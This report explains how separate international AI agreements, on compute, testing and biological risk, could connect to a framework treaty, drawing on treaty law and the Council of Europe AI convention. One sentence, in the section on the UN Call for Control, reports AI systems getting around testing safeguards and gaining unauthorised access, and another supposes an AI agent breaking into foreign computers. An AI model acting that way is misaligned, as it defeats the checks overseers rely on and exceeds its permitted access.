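# How International AI Agreements on Single Subjects Connect to a Framework Treaty

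## Framework treaties, protocols and agreements on single subjects

States can govern artificial intelligence internationally through one broad treaty, through separate agreements on narrower subjects such as computing hardware or safety testing, or through a mixture. With a mixture, they have to decide how the parts connect: whether joining one agreement requires joining another, where members send their reports, and what happens to the rest of the system when a member cheats. Governments have concluded few binding agreements on AI, so most of the evidence and much of the vocabulary come from older fields, above all environmental law, where states have been linking treaties since the 1970s.

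### What a treaty is

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the basic rules. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its title and whether it consists of one document or several related ones. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith (Article 26). It creates no duties or rights for other states unless they consent (Article 34). For example, if a handful of states agreed to limit the size of the AI models they train, the agreement would not bind a state outside the group that had its own large data centres.

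An instrument's title is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an instrument is binding if the states that concluded it intended to create legal rights and duties. The guide's examples include two declarations. The Rio Declaration of 1992 only records aspirations, while the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty. Most joint government documents on AI resemble the Rio Declaration. They can still change what governments do, but breaking one has only political consequences, and the legal means of responding to a breach (described below) do not apply.

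Treaties also differ in how many parties they have. A bilateral treaty has two and a multilateral treaty has more, with some aiming to include every state. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter on treaty design for AI, Villalobos and Maas add the plurilateral treaty, whose membership is limited to a certain group or whose parties are divided into sides. They classify the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as plurilateral because a state outside the group can join only if all existing parties agree.

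A small-group agreement is one among a few states, usually those with the most relevant capability. It may be open or closed to other states. Only 25 states and the European Community immediately signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, points out that these signatories included most of the major polluters. A treaty can therefore start with few members and still cover most of a problem if they include the main contributors to it.

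### The two-step method

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and general duties for a whole field and leaves the details to later treaties, which are called protocols. The law of treaties has no special rules for it, since the technique became established only after 1969, and Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, notes that it has no legal definition and no fixed model. In practice, though, these conventions look alike. Villalobos and Maas find that they normally contain at least three types of clause:

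- objectives, for the convention itself and for everything that will grow out of it;
- broad commitments, such as a duty to take "measures" or develop policies, which bind the parties from the start even in this vague form;
- provisions that create standing bodies, usually a conference of the parties and a secretariat to do the administrative work.

Under a framework convention, a protocol is a further treaty that turns the convention's general aims into specific duties. A state that has joined the framework normally has to consent again to be bound by a protocol, and most protocols admit only states that have already joined the framework. The word "protocol" has several other uses in diplomacy. An optional protocol, for instance, lets some parties to a treaty take on further duties that the rest do not want, while other protocols simply amend an older treaty.

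The ozone treaties are the quickest example of this method. In 1985 governments could not agree on cuts to ozone-depleting emissions, so they concluded a framework convention with institutions and some supporting duties. Two years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which had reduction schedules. Through amendments in 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999, they tightened the schedules, added new chemicals and set up a fund to help developing countries comply. European and North American states took a similar approach to air pollution that crosses borders, starting with a 1979 convention that contained no meaningful commitment to reduce emissions. By the time Gehring wrote, the convention had eight protocols, and its coverage had grown from sulphur dioxide to virtually all the important air pollutants.

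The time needed for the second step varies widely. The ozone convention's protocol entered into force only four months after the convention itself. Villalobos and Maas count eleven years between the entry into force of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and that of the Kyoto Protocol, and twenty-two years for the Paris Agreement. Negotiators often start on the next instrument before the framework is in force, which can save some time.

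Gehring thinks a framework treaty changes later bargaining even when it contains no specific duties. It defines the problem in general terms and settles who takes part in the next negotiation. It also keeps pressure on reluctant governments, because they have to keep attending meetings, reporting and facing new scientific findings in front of the others. The UNFCCC, for example, required governments to compile inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions well before any of them had accepted a binding target under it.

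### The conference of the parties

The conference of the parties is the regular meeting at which a treaty's member states review and develop it, and is typically the highest decision-making body in the treaty system. According to the Institut de Droit International (2023), a learned society of international lawyers, the conference's functions include setting priorities, using government reports to review how the parties carry out the convention, making recommendations, and revising the convention when necessary.

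Older treaties show why states set up a standing body. Conservation agreements for the Americas (1940) and Africa (1968) had no institutions of their own, and lawyers came to call them "sleeping treaties". Gehring explains the problem using the distinction in economics between complete contracts, which try to settle everything in advance, and incomplete contracts, which deliberately leave some matters to later decisions. Without a standing body, negotiators have to write something close to a complete contract, because nobody will be there to fill the gaps.

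An AI treaty might apply to any model trained with more than a stated amount of computation. If training methods improve, developers could reach the same dangerous capability with less computation, and the treaty would no longer cover the systems it was meant for. Negotiators who expect this can give the conference of the parties the power to change the threshold. Otherwise, changing it would require a formal amendment, and each government would ordinarily have to consent to it separately.

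Conferences of the parties also add procedures that the original treaty lacked. Wiersema (2009), in *The New International Law-Makers?*, describes how the conferences for wildlife trade, wetlands, ozone and climate all developed reporting or compliance procedures by consensus. These decisions can influence the parties' substantive obligations, although no parliament has ratified them as a new treaty. This makes a framework more adaptable, but it also means that a government joining one accepts some uncertainty about what its obligations will be.

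### Piecemeal treaties, hybrids and regime complexes

The alternative is the piecemeal method, in which states regulate one isolated part of a larger problem, as it stands when they negotiate, and create no mechanism for further agreements. An example would be a stand-alone treaty that bans one use of AI and provides for no conference or protocols.

Piecemeal treaties are easy to confuse with parallel regimes, which are agreements on related subjects with separate members, bodies and rules. Each parallel regime can be highly organised. Gehring counted more than 200 separately established environmental treaty systems, and almost all the modern ones had their own institutions, but they lacked a common overarching structure. Using the framework method therefore does not by itself produce an integrated regime, in which several subjects fall under one treaty system with common bodies or rules.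 States could conclude a framework convention on AI safety and another on military AI and still have to work out how the two fit together.

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions in one field, none of which is in charge of the others. Villalobos and Maas apply it to the institutions already active on AI. Institutions in a regime complex affect one another whether or not anyone planned it. In Gehring's example, the climate treaties created incentives to plant fast-growing trees, which absorb carbon dioxide. To the extent that those incentives discouraged states from preserving species-rich traditional forests, they worked against the separate treaty on biodiversity.

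States can also combine the two methods by regulating in detail the points they already agree on and leaving the rest to protocols. The Basel Convention of 1989, on hazardous waste, set detailed duties on moving waste across borders but postponed the question of who pays for damage. A protocol on liability followed ten years later. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid for AI. They would put widely agreed prohibitions into the main treaty, together with a list of protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. Whether AI needs a framework treaty at all is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how much states agree on now.

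### Duties that depend on what others do

Some treaty duties, which can be called independent, hold for each state regardless of how the others behave. The clearest case is the protection of people in wartime, where a government must not mistreat prisoners even if its enemy does. Other duties, which lawyers call interdependent, make sense only if everyone performs them. A state that gives up a weapon under an arms-control treaty relies on its rivals to do the same.

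The difference shows when somebody breaks the treaty. Article 60 of the United Nations convention on treaties deals with material breach, which covers an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty is multilateral, the other parties can respond in three ways:

- By unanimous agreement, they may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the offender alone or among all the parties.
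- A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- If a breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to further performance, any other party may suspend the treaty for itself.

The last response applies to interdependent duties, though the article does not use the word "interdependent". It is also the most drastic, because a state that uses it may stop performing its duties towards every other party, including those that have done nothing wrong. None of the three responses applies to humanitarian protections.

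Villalobos and Maas classify framework conventions as independent, meaning that each party must fulfil its general duties whatever the others do. That seems right for duties such as publishing a national policy or submitting a report. The protocols may still create interdependent duties, and a single treaty can contain both types. Interdependent obligations are also hard to define precisely, a difficulty reflected in the title of Urs (2024), *The elusiveness of 'interdependent obligations' and the invocation of responsibility*. Drafters can probably test each duty by asking whether a state would still want to perform it after learning that another party had stopped.

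### A running example: one framework and three agreements

Suppose states have concluded an AI framework convention and three sectoral agreements, each covering a single subject. "Compute" here means the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI systems.

| Agreement | Members | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI framework convention | Eighty states; open to all | Adopt a national policy on AI risk; report every year |
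| Compute agreement | Six states with advanced chip production or very large data centres | Declare large data centres; keep training runs below a ceiling |
| Testing-standards protocol | Fifty of the eighty framework parties | Require developers to test advanced models by a common method before release |
| Biological-risk agreement | Sixty states, some of them outside the framework | Prevent AI systems from helping users to make dangerous pathogens |

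The compute ceiling is clearly interdependent. If one of the six secretly trains a much larger model, the other five have held back while a rival moved ahead. The testing duty is closer to independent, since a government gains something from knowing what its own companies' models can do, even if its neighbours never test theirs. Biological risk is harder to classify, because a state benefits from safeguards on the models its own population uses, but one unsafe model released abroad could undo much of that benefit.

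One question is whether a state may join an agreement on compute without joining the framework. Suppose two of the six compute states have stayed out of the framework. The eighty framework parties cannot bind those two by a decision of their conference, however large the majority. They could require every compute state to join the framework first, but then they might lose the two states whose chips matter most. The opposite risk is that the six compute states write rules that in practice affect all other states, through the supply of chips, without giving them a say.

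The agreements also need to settle who reports to whom. An inspector visiting a data centre under the compute agreement might discover that its operator has trained a model on pathogen data. The six compute states would learn of it, but the sixty members of the biological-risk agreement, who would also want to know, would have no right to the information unless the texts required it to be shared. The six may resist such a requirement, because the same report could reveal commercial or military secrets. Reporting between the agreements would be easier to arrange if they used the same institutions. In the UNFCCC talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol, a negotiating paper suggested on grounds of economy that a protocol could use the parent convention's secretariat, its review process and even its conference.

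If one of the six hides a data centre and exceeds the ceiling, the other five may well be entitled to suspend their compute duties. But Article 60 by itself gives them no ground to suspend the biological-risk agreement, because it deals with the treaty that the offender broke. The law is less clear for a protocol and its framework. The legal definition of a treaty allows one treaty to consist of "two or more related instruments", so a government might argue that a breach of the protocol was a breach of the whole. Drafters can prevent that argument by stating the consequences of a breach in the treaty, which Article 60 allows. They can also link separate agreements by making benefits under one depend on conduct under another.

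Who would check compliance remains unsettled, and each agreement would need different evidence. Inspectors can count chips and visit buildings. Whoever checks a test result needs access to the model and the skill to rerun the test. Safeguards against biological misuse may be hard to judge from outside the company that built them. Villalobos and Maas want an international institution able to verify compliance immediately. They suggest a basic system if states will not accept a detailed one, and the conference of the parties could develop it, possibly without a new protocol. That fallback would help the eighty framework parties more than the six compute states, because two of the six do not belong to the conference. If those two refuse inspectors, the other four will have to rely on what they can observe from outside.

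## The AI agreements that exist and the connections between them

As of late 2026, the closest real counterpart to the running example's eighty-state framework is a human-rights treaty, concluded in Europe, that has not yet entered into force. The other arrangements are mostly UN advisory bodies, political declarations, and talks between the United States and China. Few of these arrangements have formal ties to each other, although many of the same governments take part in them.

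### Who has joined the Council of Europe convention

The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It comes from the Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 European states that works mainly on human rights and is separate from the European Union. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It aims to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life.

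*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists twenty states and the European Union as signatories as of October 2026. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU has ratified the convention, formally consenting to be bound by it, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

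The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. It then enters into force after a waiting period of at least three months. Even if four governments had ratified in October 2026, it would not have entered into force until February 2027. Until it does, its conference of the parties does not exist and nobody has to report to it. Under the UN convention on treaties, signatories only have to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and a government can end even that duty by making clear that it will not ratify.

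The EU's ratification counts as one, but the EU declared that the convention will apply across its territory in matters for which the EU is responsible. None of its 27 member states has signed separately.

States outside the Council of Europe face different rules depending on whether they helped to write the text. Eleven non-members took part in the drafting and may sign without an invitation. Five have signed, and the other six are Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Every other non-member, including China, India and South Korea, must wait until the convention is in force. The Council's Committee of Ministers, in which only its member governments sit, can then invite them by a two-thirds majority if every existing party agrees. The unanimity rule that Villalobos and Maas point to applies only to states that took no part in the drafting, but it is a serious obstacle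 for them, since one hostile party could keep China out indefinitely.

### What the convention covers and leaves out

The convention sets stricter requirements for AI in the public sector than in the private sector. Each party must apply it to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's purpose, but it can do so either by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe adds that such measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary.

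Each party must declare which option it has chosen and may change its declaration at any time. The three declarations that Overheid.nl lists on this point differ. Norway will apply the main obligations to companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI products and services. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes the way the treaty includes public and private actors to its negotiation within the Council of Europe. The choice matters a great deal for advanced AI because private companies build most of the leading models. A government could meet its treaty duty by encouraging those companies to follow a voluntary code.

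The treaty also exempts the activities that a compute agreement would most need to cover. It excludes national defence entirely, in wording the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. A later protocol therefore could not easily bring in military AI, because the statute excludes defence as well as the treaty.

The exemption for national security is slightly different. A party does not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, but those activities must still respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. If an intelligence agency and a hospital use the same model, the convention still covers the hospital's use.

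Research and development on systems not yet "made available for use" is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A limit on training runs would apply at this stage. According to the explanatory report, once developers make a system available, its design and development should in principle comply as well, so a company that plans a release has some reason to follow the rules early. But a company might use a model internally for months and never release it, and the wording does not settle whether that counts as making it available.

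One duty does extend to research. The parties must, "as appropriate", exchange relevant information about significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have "arisen in research contexts". If a laboratory's unreleased model proved able to manipulate voters on a large scale, its government could not use the research exemption to withhold that finding from the other parties, but the words "as appropriate" would still leave it considerable discretion.

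### The conference and the relation clause

Once the treaty is in force, its conference of the parties will have the usual functions of such a body and will also help to settle disputes. It has no fixed timetable. The Council's secretary general calls a meeting when necessary, and must call one if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks. The conference can recommend an interpretation of the treaty. According to the explanatory report, these recommendations are not legally binding, but the parties are expected to take them into account in good faith.

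The conference cannot change an obligation, unlike the body imagined earlier, which could revise a computing threshold. The Committee of Ministers must approve the text of any amendment, and then every party must accept it. The United States or Japan would have no seat on the committee, but either could block the change by withholding its acceptance. The drafters meant this procedure mainly for minor and technical changes and expected major ones to take the form of amending protocols, so it is rather odd that even a small correction needs unanimous acceptance. A framework for fast-moving technology would probably need a quicker method.

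Article 27 of the convention contains a relation clause, which sets out how a treaty relates to other treaties. Parties that have "already concluded" an agreement on the same matters may continue to apply it between themselves, as long as they respect the convention's object and purpose. According to the explanatory report, this covers agreements made before the convention, including trade agreements. The clause would therefore not cover a compute agreement concluded in 2027.

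Article 22 may offer such an agreement some protection. It leaves each party free to grant wider protection than the convention requires, and the explanatory report extends this to "future binding international instruments". An agreement against biological misuse might qualify if its members could present it as protecting the right to life. A ceiling on chips or training runs would be harder to present that way.

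The convention's strongest legal connection is with the EU. EU member states and other parties bound by EU rules are to apply those rules in their dealings with one another, within the limits of the convention's purpose. The AI Act will therefore govern the matters it covers between France and Germany, while the convention will apply in full between the EU side and Japan. The EU's declaration about private companies strengthens the connection. When the EU amends the AI Act, it also changes how it carries out the convention's provisions on private companies, without asking the other parties.

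### Whether it could hold later agreements together

The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI convention refers to its "framework character" and says that further instruments may supplement it on specific issues. The conference of its parties would have the power to consider such additions, and the Council's secretariat could support them. The convention also takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, partly so that different instruments on AI can use the same terms.

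However, no article sets out how states should adopt a protocol or whether a state must join the convention before joining a protocol. A protocol can set its own rules on both points, which makes the gap less serious. The Council of Europe did this with the two protocols it added to its 2001 Convention on Cybercrime. Subject matter and membership are bigger difficulties, and how serious they are depends on the agreement.

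The testing-standards protocol from the running example would fit best. Article 16 already obliges the parties to adopt risk-management measures that require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and after significant changes. A protocol could specify which models need testing and how. It could also close the gap left by the declarations, since states joining it could agree to bind their companies directly.

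An agreement on biological risk would fit the convention less well. The convention's concern for human rights could cover dangerous uses of a released model, but would not cover work inside a defence laboratory. States would also want the agreement to include many countries that have not signed the convention, because pathogens cross borders.

The compute agreement fits the convention worst. Its central duty would apply during training, which the research exemption normally covers, and often in facilities that governments regard as important to national security. A protocol could waive the research and security exemptions for its own parties, but defence would still be excluded. Membership is also a problem. The EU, Japan and the United States are major participants in the chip industry and have signed, but South Korea and China could join the convention only by invitation. The convention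 is therefore a plausible framework for rules about how released AI systems affect people, but a poor one for limits on computing power. States that want such limits would do better to write a separate treaty that states its relation to the convention.

### The UN bodies and the Call for Control

The United Nations can offer the broad membership that the Council of Europe lacks. In August 2025 its General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts summarise evidence without telling governments what to do. At the Dialogue, which all UN members may attend, governments and others discuss policy. The Assembly has the panel present its annual report at the Dialogue, which formally links the two bodies but places no treaty obligation on states. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can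 inspect a laboratory or decide that a government has broken a rule.

On 21 September 2026, during the UN's annual gathering of leaders, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission endorsed the statement, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the endorsers, though others can still endorse it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

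The signatories point to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They make three requests:

- Companies should publish clear safety protocols, test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, exchange reports of serious incidents and help countries in all regions to gain the expertise needed to evaluate models.
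- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models pass defined levels of capability.

The statement is not binding. Although it calls for mandatory testing, only national law or a treaty could require it. It does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting or who would measure them. Agreement would be hardest to reach on these points, and the governments with jurisdiction over the largest number of leading developers have not endorsed even the general request.

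The Call does bring some of the separate efforts closer together. El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the signatories want any new institution to build on existing international mechanisms. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed that idea and the scientific panel's first thematic brief, and he invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work. A future institution could use the panel's assessments when deciding whether a model has passed a threshold. Governments would have to write this into the institution's mandate, because Guterres's endorsement and invitation don't oblige anyone to supply evidence.

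### Arrangements among states with advanced AI

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have separately agreed on a bilateral dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, with a further exchange due by November 2026. The channel can help prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other, but it does not by itself limit what either government may build. Other states depend on whatever information the two countries decide to share, unless a later agreement gives them a right to it.

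The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a technical forum for government specialists. Ten members founded it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but no treaty requires them to accept one another's results. At least five of the ten also endorsed the Call, if the European Commission is counted because its president endorsed it. Those five could bring joint testing methods to a UN negotiation, but they would have to persuade the network's American, British and French members separately.

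In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a political declaration on secure supply chains for chips, minerals and other materials that AI depends on. Participants include Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Kingdom. These countries control much of what inspectors would want to count under a compute agreement. But Pax Silica is meant to keep supplies flowing to its participants, whereas a compute ceiling would require them to limit their own use. Participants could use the same trade relationships to check who holds advanced chips, but they would have to make a new commitment to do so, and China is outside the group.

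In July 2025 China proposed a broader body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. It might help countries that have little influence in American-led groups. It could also leave governments with competing venues for the same subject, particularly if its founding document did not explain how its work related to that of the UN panel and Dialogue.

### Which connections are real

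The table separates connections with legal or institutional force from mere overlapping membership or passing references. The convention's legal connections will take effect only when it enters into force. Overlapping membership can make negotiations easier, since the same officials often attend both sets of meetings, but it gives no state a right or a duty under the other arrangement.

| Connection | Type of tie | What it consists of |
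|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention and EU law | Legal | EU members apply EU rules among themselves; the EU carries out its duties on private companies through the AI Act |
| Council of Europe convention and earlier agreements between its parties | Legal | Parties may keep applying them if they respect the convention's purpose |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Institutional, without a treaty | The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue |
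| Council of Europe convention and the Call | Overlapping membership | Canada, Norway and the EU, the last through the Commission's president |
| Council of Europe convention and Pax Silica | Overlapping membership | Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others |
| Safety institutes' network and the Call | Overlapping membership | Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, at least |
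| Council of Europe convention and the OECD | Shared wording | The convention uses the OECD's definition of an AI system |
| Council of Europe convention and future agreements | Mention | The preamble allows for further instruments but requires none |
| The Call and the UN | Mention | Leaders ask UN members to explore a new institution |
| UN scientific panel and safety institutes | Mention | The secretary-general invites their experts to contribute |

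## Legal clauses that attach one agreement to another

Most connections between today's AI arrangements have no legal force. Governments that want binding connections will have to write them into treaties, and they can copy many of the clauses from treaties in older fields. These clauses determine who may join an agreement, which rule prevails when two agreements conflict, and which bodies the agreements share.

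### Who may join

The strictest joining rule allows only parties to the parent treaty to join a protocol. Article 16 of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* bars a state from any protocol "unless it is, or becomes at the same time, a Party to the Convention". The Montreal Protocol follows this rule. Its Article 14, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), applies the convention's provisions on protocols except where the Montreal Protocol provides otherwise. A party to the convention does not have to join any protocol.

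A closed protocol saves drafting because all its parties already share the parent's definitions, general duties and institutions. It fails if a state whose participation is essential objects to the parent. Villalobos and Maas mention that India declined to sign the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention partly because it had no role in negotiating it. The protocols to that convention are closed, so India cannot join them even if it fully agrees with them. Governments sometimes press outsiders to join by restricting trade with them, but that requires a separate clause.

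A framework can also require its members to accept a minimum number of protocols. The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) covers weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. According to the UN disarmament office's overview, *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the substantive prohibitions are all in the protocols, so a state that joined only the convention would give up very little. Article 4 therefore requires each new party to accept at least two protocols, and it can accept more at any time. The United States, one of 128 parties on the United Nations status list, ratified the convention in March 1995 but did not accept Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, until January 2009.

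The two-protocol minimum worked better at the start than it does now. In 1980 there were three protocols, so any two states that each accepted two of them had at least one in common. Now that there are five, one state could accept the first two and another the next two, and they would share no weapon rules even though both had met the minimum. Villalobos and Maas, citing the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, note a related worry that a regime loses cohesion when its members ratify different protocols.

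Under Article 7 of the weapons convention, if one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it must still observe it towards one another. This rule suits a duty to spare civilians much better than an interdependent duty, which each state observes only if the others do, such as a ceiling on AI training runs.

### Agreements open to outsiders

The third option lets states join the detailed agreement without joining the framework convention. Villalobos and Maas note that some framework conventions have "implementation agreements" of this kind.

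The law of the sea has examples of both approaches. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, sets general rules for the use of the oceans, and a 1994 agreement revised its rules on deep-seabed mining. The United States has never joined the convention. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, the two are a package for the United States, and President Clinton submitted them to the Senate together.

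Governments handled fishing differently. The *Agreement for the Implementation of the Provisions of the United Nations Convention* (1995), usually called the Fish Stocks Agreement, covers fish that migrate long distances or cross the boundaries of national waters. The United Nations records that Article 37 opened the agreement to all states, whether or not they had joined the parent convention. The United States, a major fishing power, has therefore been able to accept the fishing rules without accepting the rest of the convention. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS)* still treats US membership in the convention as an open question.

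Letting states join an agreement without joining its parent treaty has two drawbacks. States have less reason to join the parent, since they can obtain the part they want without the rest. Outsiders also have no vote in the parent's bodies, so drafters cannot simply rely on those bodies to run the new agreement. The Fish Stocks Agreement has its own parts on compliance, enforcement and disputes. Its disputes part applies the parent convention's procedures to all parties to the agreement, including those that never joined the parent. Drafters of an AI agreement could do the same to give outsiders access to a framework treaty's dispute procedure.

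### When two treaties conflict

Joining rules do not prevent two agreements from making incompatible demands. Suppose the AI framework convention requires each party to describe every very large training run in its annual report. Some years later, the compute agreement requires its members to keep those details secret. State A belongs to both agreements, and state B only to the framework.

Article 30 of the United Nations convention on treaties sets the default rules for successive treaties on the same subject. If every framework party had also joined the compute agreement, the later treaty would prevail, and the framework would apply only where the two were compatible. Under Article 59, the compute agreement might end the framework if the parties intended to replace it or if the two could not be applied together. The later treaty also prevails between any two states that belong to both.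 Between A and B, however, only the treaty they share applies. B never agreed to the secrecy rule, so A must still give B a full report.

If state C belongs only to the compute agreement, A owes C secrecy under that agreement. Article 30 makes clear which obligation applies between each pair of states, but A cannot meet both obligations, because once it describes a training run to B, the details are no longer secret from the framework's members. Nor does the article excuse A, since its last paragraph leaves open A's responsibility for signing or applying a treaty that conflicts with what it owes another state. In practice, A has to choose which obligation to break and then deal with the government it has let down.

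*Aplicación de tratados sucesivos concernientes a la misma materia* (2017), a Spanish-language study of Article 30, describes conflicts of this sort as among the most complex problems in the law of treaties. The legal commentary *Article 30* attributes the difficulty to the lack of a central legislator. Treaties generally have no ranking like the one that places a constitution above a statute within a country.

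The wording of Article 30 leaves other problems for AI agreements. It does not define "the same subject-matter", so a government could argue that a human-rights convention and a limit on computing power are about different things. It also does not explain how to date a treaty. A framework might be older than a compute agreement, while the conference decision that created the reporting duty is newer. Applying the rules separately to each pair of states also does not work for interdependent duties. A state can send a report to one government and withhold it from another, but it cannot respect a training ceiling towards only some of the parties.

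### Changes among some of the parties

Article 41 covers a narrower case, in which some parties to a treaty want to change it only among themselves. They may do so if the treaty allows it. If the treaty does not address the point, the change must leave the other parties' rights and duties intact and must not touch a provision essential to the treaty's purpose as a whole. The group normally has to notify the other parties first.

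Four of the six compute states belong to the framework. Under Article 41, they could agree to test one another's models more strictly than the framework requires, since the other seventy-six parties would lose nothing, but they could not agree to drop training runs from their annual reports, because the other parties have a right to those reports. A ceiling on training runs probably does not need Article 41, because it adds a new duty without changing the framework's duties.

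The article has two weaknesses here. Only parties to a treaty can modify it, so the two compute states outside the framework cannot take part. The convention on treaties also provides no procedure for deciding whether a change harms the other parties. If B thinks the four have reduced its rights, it can protest, but nobody has to rule on the complaint unless the framework has its own dispute procedure.

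### Relation clauses

Drafters can avoid relying on these defaults by including a relation clause, which settles in advance how the treaties interact if they conflict. *Successive Treaties*, a chapter by a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, calls the rules of Article 30 residual, meaning that they matter mainly when the treaties themselves do not settle the question. The effect of a relation clause depends greatly on which treaty it gives priority.

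One type of clause makes its treaty subject to another, and the other treaty then prevails under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A second type gives its own treaty priority. The best-known example is Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which a member's Charter obligations override its obligations under any other treaty. A third type preserves existing duties. For example, Article 2 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bars interpreting the convention or its protocols in a way that detracts from other duties under the law of armed conflict.

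A clause giving the compute agreement priority over the framework treaty would not help state A, because it would bind only states that had accepted it, and B has not. Article 103 of the UN Charter avoids this problem because almost every state is a member of the UN. The members can solve A's problem by providing in the compute agreement that a member's framework duties come first. C accepts this when it joins, so it cannot complain later when A sends B a full report, but the members keep fewer secrets than they wanted.

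Relation clauses don't settle which agreement prevails if the clauses in the framework and the compute agreement each give priority to their own agreement, or each to the other one. Governments then have to argue about Article 30 again. The drafters of the second agreement should therefore check the first one before writing their own clause. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, has a clause that protects only agreements its parties have already concluded.

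The 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, in force since January 2026, uses a softer clause. When governments negotiated it, separate bodies already regulated fishing, shipping and seabed mining in the same waters. Article 5 requires the parties to interpret and apply the agreement in a way that does not undermine those bodies or the treaties they operate under. If a proposed conservation measure falls within another body's powers, the agreement's conference of the parties can recommend the measure to that body.

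This helped to reassure governments that valued the existing bodies, but the agreement does not define "undermine". Suppose the AI framework had a similar clause, and a compute body with the power to set a ceiling on training runs had failed to set one for five years. If the framework's conference then recommended its own ceiling, it would breach the clause on a strict reading, because setting ceilings is within the compute body's powers, but not on a looser reading, because there was no existing ceiling to weaken. The strict reading would let an inactive body block everyone else. Drafters could avoid that by protecting only the measures another body has adopted, instead of everything it has the power to do.

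### Shared bodies and separate votes

Agreements can also share the institutions that run them. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* defines "Secretariat" as the secretariat of its parent convention. The convention requires its secretariat to perform any functions a protocol assigns to it.

The ozone treaties have separate meetings that can take place side by side. According to the UN Environment Programme's page *Article 11*, ordinary meetings of the protocol's parties coincide with the convention's conference unless the parties decide otherwise. In November 2014 the two groups met in Paris with a single agenda. This was the tenth meeting for the convention and the twenty-sixth for the protocol, according to the *Report of the tenth meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2014). The protocol's parties must therefore have met without the convention's conference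 at least sixteen times, which suggests that the detailed agreement needed attention far more often than the framework did.

Votes on the convention and on its protocol are separate, even at a joint meeting. Under Article 16 of the ozone convention, only a protocol's parties can make decisions about it, such as adjusting its reduction schedules or adopting its budget. The convention's conference can discuss and recommend an amendment to the protocol but cannot adopt it. A compute protocol would need the same rule, because otherwise seventy-six states without very large data centres could outvote the six that have them.

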